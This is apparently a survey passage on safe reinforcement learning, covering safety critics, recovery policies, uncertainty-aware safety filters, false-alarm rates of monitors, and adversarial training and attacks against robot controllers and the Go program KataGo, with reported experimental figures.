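Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The danger of an action is the danger of the situation it leads to, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The factor 1 − c(s) becomes zero at the first violation, so later violations are not counted. The critic learns from recorded steps, so it needs no model of the environment. For each step, the training algorithm compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts the critic's network to reduce the squared difference.

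With γ equal to 1, Q_c is the probability that the agent will ever break the rule. Designers usually choose a smaller γ, which limits how early the critic can flag a violation. If γ is 0.9, a certain crash ten steps away has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one thirty steps away has a value of about 0.04. A critic that rejects actions with values above 0.05 would not reject those leading to the second crash until it was closer.

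Unlike a shield's risk table, a critic estimates the chance of a violation if the agent follows its usual policy after the current action. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that training data from an early, poor policy makes the critic overestimate risk, because even a safe action may be followed by unsafe ones that lead to a violation. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already filtering the actions.

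The filter draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it chooses the one with the lowest estimate. In one test, the agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer detour. The agent crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2 and took the detour when ε was 0.05.

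Srinivasan and colleagues first trained an agent and a critic in a setting where failures did no harm, then moved both to a harder version of the task. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. With the critic, the robot fell in about 5% of attempts while learning, about a third as often as without it. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a cube, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often of all the methods tested, but an agent without a critic became better at the task.

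They also prove that every policy tried during the second stage stays within the limit. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the first stage covered every state and action that occurs in the second, and that a safe action always exists. They made none of these assumptions in the experiments, and they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as an open problem.

### Recovery RL and a learned fallback policy

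Rejecting an action leaves open what the machine should do instead. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a second policy for this purpose. The task policy pursues only the reward. The recovery policy, a learned fallback policy, tries only to lower the critic's estimate. At each step the system evaluates the task policy's proposal and executes

- the proposed action, if Q_c(s, a) ≤ ε;
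- the recovery policy's action, otherwise.

Control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

The critic and the recovery policy need data on violations before the task policy starts to explore. Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied recordings in which they steered the agent into nearby obstacles, or shook a robot's gripper near a stack of blocks until the stack was likely to topple. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, and performance fell sharply with fewer. The recordings didn't have to show the agent succeeding at its task, but somebody had to cause violations on purpose, which is harder to do with a system such as an aircraft.

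Recovery RL measured successes per violation during learning. In six simulated tasks, its method achieved a ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The comparison was fairer than most, since the competing methods that used a critic received the same one with the same early training. They differed in how they used it, mainly as a penalty when training a single policy. On a surgical robot that had to reach a point without touching obstacles, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, over three training runs each.

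The recovery policy was a weak point. In most tasks it was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the response came too late or was the wrong one. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the detection encouraging because the system could call a human when the critic detects danger, though this would help only if the human had enough time to act.

On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that followed the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for the critic's mistakes. A policy that searches for actions with low estimated risk will also find dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates. One remedy is to train the critic against an adversary that looks for such errors.

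### Monitors for unfamiliar states

A learned monitor can be most wrong in situations missing from its training data, with no sign of the error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this happens in a robot that works from camera images. The robot uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after an action. The safety filter learns entirely from these predictions. In a simple driving example, the training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the next step. A filter trained on such predictions would rate the path as safe.

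The filter works with a safety margin ℓ(z), where z is the compressed state and a negative margin means failure. It computes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over the available actions and z′ is the predicted next state. V is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable, and the fallback policy takes over when V comes close to zero.

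To detect unreliable predictions, the system trains five to ten small networks to predict the next state. Their predictions differ more where training data is scarce. Seo and colleagues use a measure of this disagreement that excludes ordinary randomness, since a noisy but familiar situation is not a reason to intervene. They count any step with disagreement u above a threshold as a failure by replacing ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and a multiple of (threshold − u). The fallback policy then learns to avoid both unfamiliar situations and known failures.

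They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples held back from training. For each of 100 held-back runs on one task, they recorded the level of disagreement that 95% of the run's steps stayed below. The threshold was the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar runs the monitor will catch.

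In simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 attempts. A filter without the disagreement check reduced this to 30%, and adding the check reduced it to 20%. But with the check, the filter intervened on about 38% of actions, up from 7%, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, up from 1%. A cruder measure that mixed disagreement with ordinary randomness reduced failures to 18%, but 28% of attempts ran out of time.

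Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the full filter, compared with 82% for the filter without the check. All the recordings were failures, so this test can't measure how often the filter would disturb safe play.

The check matters most when examples of failure are rare. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones, the filter without the check classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while the full filter misclassified 5%. Once the data included 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate.

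The robot can also start in an unfamiliar state, or drift into one despite the filter. If even the fallback action produces too much disagreement, the system halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga test, it kept working when one block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different. Seo and colleagues warn that the world model can still be wrong about familiar situations that pass the check. The check also doesn't test for deliberate tampering with the images, and an attacker may try to keep disagreement low.

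### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 precedes a violation, and that a monitor flags 95% of those steps and 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe steps. The share of alarms that are true is

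95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

Catching the last five dangerous steps would barely change this figure, because the safe steps produce nearly all the alarms. The monitor would have to flag only about 1 safe step in 1,000, a tenth of the original rate, for half of its alarms to be true.

If this monitor checks the machine ten times a second and stops it at every alarm, it will cause a false stop about every ten seconds. Assuming that stopping always works, it makes between ten and eleven false stops for each violation it prevents. That ratio might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that could injure someone, if each stop delayed work by a second. On a highway, where sudden braking can itself cause a collision, the monitor could make the car more dangerous. More false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder. Recovery RL replaces one action at a time, so a false alarm causes a detour rather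 than a halt, although the unfinished attempts in Seo and colleagues' block test show that repeated detours can keep a task from being completed.

A monitor that only warns does not interrupt the machine, but someone has to respond to its alarms. When ten out of eleven alarms are false, a supervisor has good reason to take the next one less seriously, and may miss the true one. The monitor also misses five of the hundred dangerous steps, so the supervisor can't assume that a step without an alarm is safe.

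Designers can require two alarms in a row before the monitor acts. If its errors on successive steps were independent, and each danger lasted at least two steps, about 90% of the remaining alarms would be true. But successive states are usually very similar, so a monitor that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Waiting for a second alarm also leaves less time to act, and on the highway SMARLA's warnings came only three steps ahead on average.

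The share of alarms that are true also falls as the policy improves. The highway agent that SMARLA monitored crashed in 59 of 1,000 runs, and a little under half of the alarms were true. If a better agent crashed in only 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor kept the same error rates, about 1.4% of its alarms would be true.

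## Adversarial training of the policy

A monitor can only respond to the actions that the policy proposes. Adversarial training aims to make the dangerous proposals rarer.

### The objective and the training loop

Write π for the policy, ν for the adversary, r_t for the reward at step t and γ for the discount factor. Adversarial training looks for a policy that solves

max_π min_ν E[Σ γ^t r_t].

The adversary chooses disturbances within its perturbation budget ε to minimise the return, and the policy maximises the return under those disturbances.

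Suppose the cart can start braking at 3 or 4 m/s, 10 m from the wall. Its reward is its initial speed if it stops in time and −10 if it hits the wall. With full braking it can stop from either speed. With half braking it needs 9 m from 3 m/s and 16 m from 4 m/s. If the brakes drop to half strength in one run out of a hundred, the faster approach earns 3.86 on average and the slower one earns 3, so ordinary training favours 4 m/s. An adversary that can halve the braking reduces the reward for the faster approach to −10 but leaves the slower one at 3, so adversarial training favours 3 m/s.

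This objective takes account of a crash only if the crash lowers the reward. The safety version gives safety cost its own limit:

maximise J_r subject to max_ν J_c ≤ d.

The limit d must now hold under the most harmful adversary within the budget. J_c is still an average, so a policy can meet even this limit and still cause rare disasters.

No method can solve these problems exactly for large neural networks. The usual algorithm approximates a solution by alternating between the two agents:

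1. Keep the adversary fixed, run the policy against it, and update the policy to earn more reward.
2. Keep the policy fixed, run the two together again, and update the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's.
3. Repeat both steps until the policies stop improving or the training time runs out.

Each update is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the same learning algorithm can train both agents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* explains that the adversary has to keep learning because a policy trained against a fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's disturbances and remain vulnerable to others.

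### Training against forces

The designer of a walking robot cannot list every way in which a real floor may differ from the simulated one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* represents these differences as forces applied by an adversary during training. Extra friction under a foot, for example, acts like a force against the foot's motion. The designer chooses where the adversary may push and how hard, and can also let it do things the robot cannot, such as change the friction during a run.

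In one test, the policy moved a cart to balance a pole. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The pole would then fall unless the cart sped up further, which could take it out of bounds. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm because the policy could have rebalanced the pole by slowing the cart down.

The experiments covered five simulated bodies, with 50 training runs for each. Policies trained with the adversary kept more of their reward when the body's mass or the friction changed. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. Without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary policy. On a one-legged hopper the two were almost equal, at 3,590 for the adversarially trained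 policy and 3,614 for the ordinary one.

These tests measured reward, which partly reflected safety because a robot that stays upright receives more reward. They did not measure safety cost or check any separate safety rule.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) sets up the same game, but the adversary alters the policy's actions. The tests again include bodies with a different mass than in training.

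### Safe sets under the worst disturbance

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, trained the adversary to break the safety rule instead of lowering the reward. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative when the state breaks the rule. They compute

V(x) = min{h(x), max_u min_a V(x′)},

where u is the policy's action, a is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. Seo and colleagues' filter computes the same value without the minimum over disturbances, so V is now the margin that the policy can guarantee against the adversary. The states with V ≥ 0 form the robust invariant set, from which the policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does within its budget.

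If the adversary can cancel half of the cart's braking, the stopping distance grows from v²/2 to v². At 3 m/s, the robust invariant set excludes every position less than 9 m from the wall, while the ordinary set excludes only those less than 4.5 m away. Li and colleagues tested their method on a problem with the same proportions, in which a body moves on a line with a control force of up to 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.5. The set the networks learned closely matched the exact one.

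Li and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states, their algorithm converges to the largest robust invariant set. The algorithm alternates between calculating the worst case for the current policy and improving the policy against it. The proof uses a discounted version of V, which approaches V as the discount factor approaches 1. The proof does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

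A policy that only maximises V stays as far from danger as it can and ignores its task. Li and colleagues therefore train another policy to maximise reward while choosing actions that keep the predicted margin at or above zero. They enforce this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the constrained methods described earlier. But λ applies to the average margin over recorded states, so a large margin in one state can make up for a negative margin in another.

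The method was tested on two simulated tasks, with disturbances of up to half the maximum control input. In one, a cart had to reach a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a drone had to follow a circle while staying within a set range of heights. Across five training runs per task, the trained policies never violated these limits, with or without the adversary. Two safe reinforcement learning algorithms that do not account for disturbances often violated the limits when the adversary was present.

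These tests used the adversary that had trained alongside Li and colleagues' own policy. A new adversary trained against the finished policy, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, would have been a stricter test.

### False observations and smoothness

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks on a policy's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy a reading ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment transitions from s. In most of the paper's experiments, B(s) contains every reading in which each number is within ε of its true value.

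"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" proves that when an adversary can misreport the state, there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another. A policy that chooses actions at random can also outperform every deterministic policy. In an example with three states, the adversary makes the policy that would be best without interference always pick the wrong action and earn nothing. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

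They also limit the harm that false readings can do. For a given policy, the largest loss of expected return is at most

α · max_s max_ŝ D(π(s), π(ŝ)),

where D measures how much the action probabilities change between the true and the false reading, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although the total return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore useful only if D stays below about 0.005. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly as a reason to keep D small.

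To do this, they add a penalty, the smoothness regulariser, to the usual training loss:

κ · Σ_s max_ŝ D(π(s), π(ŝ)),

where κ sets its weight. For each recorded state, the algorithm searches for the permitted reading that changes the policy's action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change.

With the regulariser, the agent acts on true readings throughout training, and the penalty discourages any change of action, harmful or not. In adversarial training, the agent acts on false readings and learns from the consequences. It can learn to keep a greater distance from danger, which the penalty alone does not encourage, but only if the adversary finds the false readings that lead to harm.

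The regulariser did much better than a simple form of adversarial training. On a simulated humanoid, an ordinary policy earned a reward of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. A policy that was attacked on half of its training steps earned only 234 even without an attack. A policy trained with the regulariser earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack.

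Part of the problem was that the adversary looked for observations that would make the agent expect little reward, but an attack's harm depends on what the agent's action does in the true state. The attacks disrupted learning without preparing the policy for stronger attacks.

Designers can also build smoothness into the network itself. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) does this for agents with a finite set of actions, using a network whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in its input.

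### Learned adversaries for observations

Smoothness cannot correct every weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the policy is a table for moving around a grid, with no neural network to smooth. The adversary reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, which makes the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers its earlier readings and actions avoids nearly all of this harm.

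In the 2021 paper, the adversary is also trained by reinforcement learning. It observes the true state, slightly changes the reading the policy receives, and is rewarded with the negative of the policy's reward. It needs no access to the policy's weights. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack lowered the return from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

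Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the policy and training the adversary. They compared this method with the regulariser and tried policies with and without memory. The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack. Each row reports the agent with median robustness from 21 training runs. Hopper has one leg, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two.

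| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Smoothness regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned adversary, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
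| Learned adversary, memory and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination of all three methods did best under attack on every task, although its lead on Walker2d was tiny. On Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, the learned adversary achieved little without the regulariser. But the regulariser halved HalfCheetah's return without an attack, and at its highest setting it reduced Hopper's to 1,436.

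### Attacks that raise reward and safety cost together

An attack that lowers reward can make an agent safer. If false sensor readings make a car slow down, it earns less reward but is less likely to break a speed limit. Readings that understate its speed may instead make it speed up, so that it earns more reward while breaking the limit. An operator who monitors only the car's progress would not notice the violation.

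*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens. It calls a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that keeps its safety cost within the limit d. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the best one. So if false readings raise the best safe policy's expected reward above its normal level, they also push its safety cost above d.

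The argument does not show how far the cost will exceed d, and it applies only if the budget allows the adversary to raise the reward. A trained network also only approximates the best safe policy.

Liu and colleagues built two attackers on this basis. Their maximum-reward attacker chooses the reading

ν(s) = argmax_ŝ E[Q_r(s, a)], with a drawn from π(ŝ),

where Q_r estimates the future reward of taking action a in the true state s. Their maximum-cost attacker replaces Q_r with a safety critic, Q_c. Both start from the true reading and move it in small steps in the direction that most increases the estimate, staying within the budget.

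They attacked policies trained with a standard constrained algorithm on six simulated tasks with a cost limit of 5. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries but must obey a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. Without an attack, the policies had average costs below 5 on every task.

In 200-step episodes of the car's Run task, the maximum-reward attack raised the return from 561 to 625 and the safety cost from 0.2 to 184. Random noise within the same budget raised the cost to only 17. An attack that changed the car's actions as much as possible lowered the return to 501 and left the cost near zero.

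The maximum-reward attack was sometimes noticeable. On the drone's Circle task, it raised the cost from about 5 to 20, but the return fell from 707 to 122. The attacker chooses readings using a learned estimate of reward, and in this case those readings did not raise the actual reward.

### Training with the new attackers

To defend against these attacks, Liu and colleagues ran the policy on false readings during training and updated it with the constrained algorithm. They then updated the critics and the attacker, and repeated the process. They increased the attacker's budget gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the agent from exploring enough to learn the task. The table compares ordinary policies with policies trained against the maximum-reward attacker. Each cost is the higher of the two averages under the new attacks, and each return is measured without an attack.

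| Task | Ordinary return | Ordinary cost under attack | Defended return | Defended cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 89 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 24 | 358 | 6.8 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 81 | 123 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost under attack on every task, but the cost remained above the limit of 5 on three of the six. The training also lowered the return, by about 11% on the car's Run task and by about half on the drone's Circle task.

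In theory, training against the maximum-cost attacker gives a stronger guarantee. A policy that stays within the limit under the attack that causes the highest possible cost also does so under every other attack with the same budget. On the drone's Run task, however, a policy trained this way had an average cost of 3.0 under the maximum-cost attack and 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack. The maximum-cost attacker had therefore not found the worst readings, so the guarantee did not apply. Other researchers have since tested these defended policies with new attacks.

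Liu and colleagues also tested the smoothness regulariser, which was much less effective at controlling safety cost. On Ant's Run task, the cost under the maximum-reward attack was 123 with the regulariser and 121 without it. A likely reason is that the regulariser limits how much the action changes but does not move the policy away from the safety limit. If a robot already runs just below its speed limit, a small change in action is enough to exceed it. The adversarially trained policies earned less reward, which is consistent with staying further from the limit.

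Liu and colleagues also used their own attackers to choose the false readings for the regulariser, but the resulting policies earned almost no reward on Ant's Circle task. They explain that the attackers pick readings that lead to highly rewarded actions, while the regulariser forces the policy to respond to them as it would in less rewarding states. The policy therefore never learns the better actions. The regulariser did work well alongside a learned adversary in the 2021 results, but there the agent also acted on the false readings during training.

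### Retraining on failures found by search

In the retraining that Hamilton and colleagues count as adversarial training, engineers start with a policy that already performs well. They search for starting states or disturbances that make it fail, add these cases to the training data, train further and search again. The search for failing runs in Zolfagharian's thesis could supply these cases. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* compares its adversary to hard-example mining, in which a classifier trains mainly on the examples it gets wrong.

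Starting adversarial training with a competent policy avoids exposing an untrained one to more attacks than it can handle. Engineers can also examine each failure before using it for training. But stored failures become less useful as the policy changes, because new weaknesses may appear elsewhere.

An early method for Atari games also stored attacked images along with the agent's other experience. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that this raised the score under attack at Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, from −21 to −5. When they tested the same approach with a stronger attack, the score was −21 again.

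### Why adversarial training fails

Training against a weak adversary can leave a policy no more robust than before. In 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an older method trained a Hopper policy against an adversary that relied on the agent's critic. Under the strongest attack, the policy received a reward of 291, less than half that of the ordinary policy. Testing it only against the training adversary would not have revealed this.

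An adversary that is too strong can prevent learning. If every push knocks a robot over, the policy cannot learn which actions keep it upright. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the largest permitted disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice. It therefore gives the adversary an extra reward for using weak disturbances. Early in training, weak disturbances are enough to make the policy fail. As the policy improves, the adversary gains more from stronger ones.

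*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the policy and makes training unstable. To address this, it trains both agents on the ratio of the total cost, which the policy tries to minimise, to the total squared size of the disturbances. Doubling every disturbance therefore helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The designer doesn't have to add a separate penalty for large disturbances and tune its weight.

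Training can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a robot can lean left or right to brace itself against a push. The adversary pushes it to the right, so the robot learns to lean left. The adversary then switches to pushing left, the robot learns to lean right, and pushes to the right work again. The robot may never learn to stand upright, even if it could withstand a moderate push from either side that way.

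Ideally, neither agent could do better by changing only its own policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this balance can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks. It rewards both agents for varying their actions, on a schedule that changes during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same game, and adds risk sensitivity and a regulariser for the critic.

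Adversarial training can make a policy too cautious even when it succeeds. If the adversary can cancel 90% of the cart's braking, the cart needs 45 m to stop from 3 m/s. If the adversary can cancel all the braking, the only safe speed is zero. An adversary budget larger than the disturbances that actually occur therefore lowers the policy's reward, but too small a budget leaves the policy unprepared for them.

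Adversarial training is also hard to do on a real machine. Li and colleagues report considerable violations during training and conclude that their method should be used in a simulator. Liu and colleagues add that attacking the agent while it collects data could be expensive in the real world. But a policy trained in simulation learns to withstand only the disturbances the simulator can reproduce.

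## How well adversarial training holds against new attacks

A policy that withstands the adversary it trained with may still fail against another. Researchers have built new attacks against defended policies for simulated vehicles, Go and video games after training ended, and most of these policies failed again.

### An attack that needs only recordings

Liu and colleagues' attackers use the policy's own critics, which outsiders can rarely access. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only 20 recorded safe runs and a simulator of the same task. The attacker trains its own agent in the simulator, along with a network that distinguishes the recorded states from those the agent visits and a model that predicts the next state. During the attack, it looks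 for the false reading within the budget that would lead its agent towards states unlike the recorded ones. It then feeds that reading to the real policy, which may well respond similarly.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks. Four are the Circle and Run tasks that Liu and colleagues used for the car and the drone (CarCircle, CarRun, DroneCircle and DroneRun). In the fifth, a car must not exceed 10 km/h on a road map from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

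Without an attack, the undefended policies had average costs of about 1 or less. At the largest budgets, the attack raised the cost to 125 on CarCircle, 55 on DroneCircle and about 256 on both Run tasks, in episodes of at most 300 steps. It did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than the maximum-reward and maximum-cost attacks, despite their access to the policy's critics.

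Across 11 pairs of separately trained policies, attacking one policy with recordings of the other typically worked about as well as using the target's own recordings. Keeping a policy's logs private therefore offers little protection if someone else publishes recordings of the same task.

The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot that drove round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack or the 5 runs with random noise. Fan and colleagues changed the readings inside the software, after a network had compressed the camera image. The test shows what an attacker could do after breaking into the robot's perception system, but not whether anyone could fool the camera from outside.

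### How the defended policies fared

Liu and colleagues had released six defended versions of their policies. Three had trained on false readings, chosen by the maximum-reward attacker, by the maximum-cost attacker or at random. The other three used the smoothness regulariser, with different ways of choosing the readings it compares. The table gives the average safety cost under Fan and colleagues' attack at ε = 0.10.

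| Policy | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against maximum-reward attacker | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against maximum-cost attacker | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regulariser, standard | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regulariser, maximum-cost readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regulariser, maximum-reward readings | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

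On CarCircle, training on false readings cut the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the same policies had costs of 65 to 72 under the new attack. A tester who tried only noise would have concluded that the defence had solved most of the problem. The two policies trained against learned attackers did little better than the one trained on noise.

Training on false readings failed to protect the drone, but the results don't show that it made the policy more dangerous. The DroneRun column seems to suggest that it did, but the comparison is unreliable because the undefended policy's figure of 65.6 is far below its worst case. In a separate test of the undefended policies at the same budget, random noise alone produced a cost of 129 on DroneRun. When Fan and colleagues let the attacker calculate the real policy's responses instead of relying on its own agent, the cost was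 267, higher than any in the table.

The regularised policies had lower costs than the undefended one on every task. The best of them on CarCircle still had a fairly low cost, 7.5, even when the attacker could calculate its responses. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that the regulariser did not reduce the cost on Ant's Run task. The regularised policies may have lower costs because they do less and so stay further from the safety limits. On DroneRun, regularisation lowered the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues excluded one regularised policy from that task because its return was close to zero.

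Another result from the same paper supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues attacked CarRun policies trained without an adversary, using a different constrained algorithm, FOCOPS. These policies drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the usual one. Their cost was zero at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could calculate their responses. At 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual policy. On this task, a modest safety margin gave considerable protection without adversarial training.

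Each figure in the table comes from 50 episodes of one trained network. That gives a good estimate for that network, but another training run with the same method might produce a stronger or weaker policy. The gap between 0.8 and 96.8 on CarCircle is probably too large to be explained by variation between training runs, but the differences between 65.1, 66.6 and 71.9 could easily be explained that way.

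Fan and colleagues also tried to protect the policies by corrupting the recordings, either adding noise to the observations or actions or replacing a quarter or half of the runs with random behaviour. On CarCircle, the change in the attack's harm ranged from a 29% decrease to a 25% increase. On DroneRun, the corruption sometimes made the attack up to 25 times as harmful. It usually helped on DroneCircle, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training a policy.

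### How return and total cost can hide the danger

Like Liu and colleagues' attacks, this one could raise the safety cost with little effect on the return. At the smallest budget on MetaDrive, the attack made the car break the speed limit in about 8 steps per episode, up from almost none, while the return fell by less than 1%. At the largest budget, the car broke the limit in about 12 steps and the return fell by 4%.

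On DroneRun, the return rose from 829 to 964 as the attacker's budget grew, while the cost rose from 9 to 256. Both returns are below the 1,137 that the policy earned without an attack, so an operator could have noticed a problem. But an operator who looked only at the return would have thought the weakest attack was the most serious, because it lowered the return the most.

Total cost can mislead too, because it depends on how long the episode lasts:

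total cost = violations per step × number of steps.

Suppose a drone breaks a rule in 20% of 300 steps, for a total of 60 violations. A stronger attack raises the rate to 40% but makes the drone crash after 100 steps, so the total falls to 40 even though the drone behaved less safely.

This happened on DroneCircle, where the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% to 26% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The average total cost was 55 at a budget of 0.05 but 43 at 0.10. The DroneCircle figures in the table above are total costs at 0.10, so a defended policy that kept the drone flying longer could have a higher cost than one that let it crash.

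The definition of the cost can make this worse. On MetaDrive, only speeding carries a cost. A collision ends the episode without adding any cost, so a car that crashed immediately would be scored as perfectly safe. When the wheeled robot left the track, Fan and colleagues counted every step it had not yet driven as a violation. Under this definition, the average cost was 9% of steps without an attack and 65% with one.

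### Go programs and their defences

The longest series of attacks and defences comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The adversary is an opponent that makes legal moves and cannot tamper with the program's observations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

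Wang and colleagues' first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. They then added a fixed rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With this rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured all of it. This adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

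From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games in one test against a later version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

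Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. For nine rounds, they also alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary. They then built a program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. The table combines their results with Wang and colleagues' earlier one and a figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack.

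| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

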